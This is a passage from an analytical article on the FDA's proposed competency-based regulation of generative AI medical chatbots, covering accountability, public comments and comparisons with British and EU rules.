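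The comparison with the average clinician is weakest on accountability. A doctor who repeatedly ignores chest pain can lose their license and income, which gives them a reason to be careful. A model has no license or income to lose, so penalties can influence only the company behind it. Digital Health Insights considers it unclear how the comparison would fit with rules on liability for harm. If a chatbot that performs as well as the median nurse misses a heart attack, its test score won't settle who is responsible.

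There is also a legal difficulty in the United States, where states license doctors and the FDA authorizes devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and worry about confusion between regulators.

The FDA's plan makes better use of the comparison with licensing doctors than the word "license" suggests. Testing several skills and then observing the product in practice is sensible for software as well as for people. But passing should count as evidence about one version of a product in one intended use, not as a reason to give it the general trust that patients place in a licensed doctor.

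### More than 500 comments

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments and described the advice as varied. Reuter (2026) writes in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a guide to managing risk and planning tests, but doesn't want them to become a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine, so that different companies would place similar products at the same position on the axes. It also wants the FDA to develop the tests with industry and standards bodies.

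The Chamber objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that provides information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is fair, but a patient who reads something frightening or reassuring may not wait for the appointment. A manufacturer that relies on the appointment as a safeguard should have to show that patients do wait.

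The Chamber also rejects the idea of general "competency", because the word could imply that a device has humanlike abilities. It prefers to test specific tasks, such as collecting information or recognizing when a patient needs more urgent care. The disagreement may be small in practice, because the FDA already proposes to test the finished device for its intended use, and several of the FDA's ten elements are close to the tasks the Chamber lists.

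Clinicians' groups were more concerned with responsibility. Vaidya reports that they want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This would fill part of the accountability gap left by the comparison with doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight that varies with risk and leaves room for responsible innovation.

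Patients who can't get an appointment may benefit from earlier access to a chatbot, but they will also bear the harm if its tests were too lenient. Under a system based on examinations, the update notices that one patient has asked for could also state whether the new version had been retested.

### Britain and the European Union

Michelle Tarver, who leads the FDA's device center, hopes the agency's approach could become a model for regulators elsewhere, according to an FDA press release. Britain's MHRA has begun with individual products through its AI Airlock program. The maximum hallucination rate proposed at the program's workshop is closer to a traditional pass mark than to a doctor's examination.

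The EU mainly regulates generative devices under its existing law. Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions by the harm those decisions could cause. Such software is usually Class IIa, but it is Class IIb if a decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. Under this rule, the chest-pain chatbot would probably be Class III, and an independent organization called a notified body would have to assess it before sale.

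This resembles the FDA's axis of consequences, but Rule 11 has no separate scale for independence, so a program that advises a cardiologist about a possible heart attack could be in the same class as one that advises the patient directly. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, addresses independence by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI, including medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. For a chatbot that someone consults alone at night, the manufacturer would have to work out who could provide that oversight and whether they could act in time.
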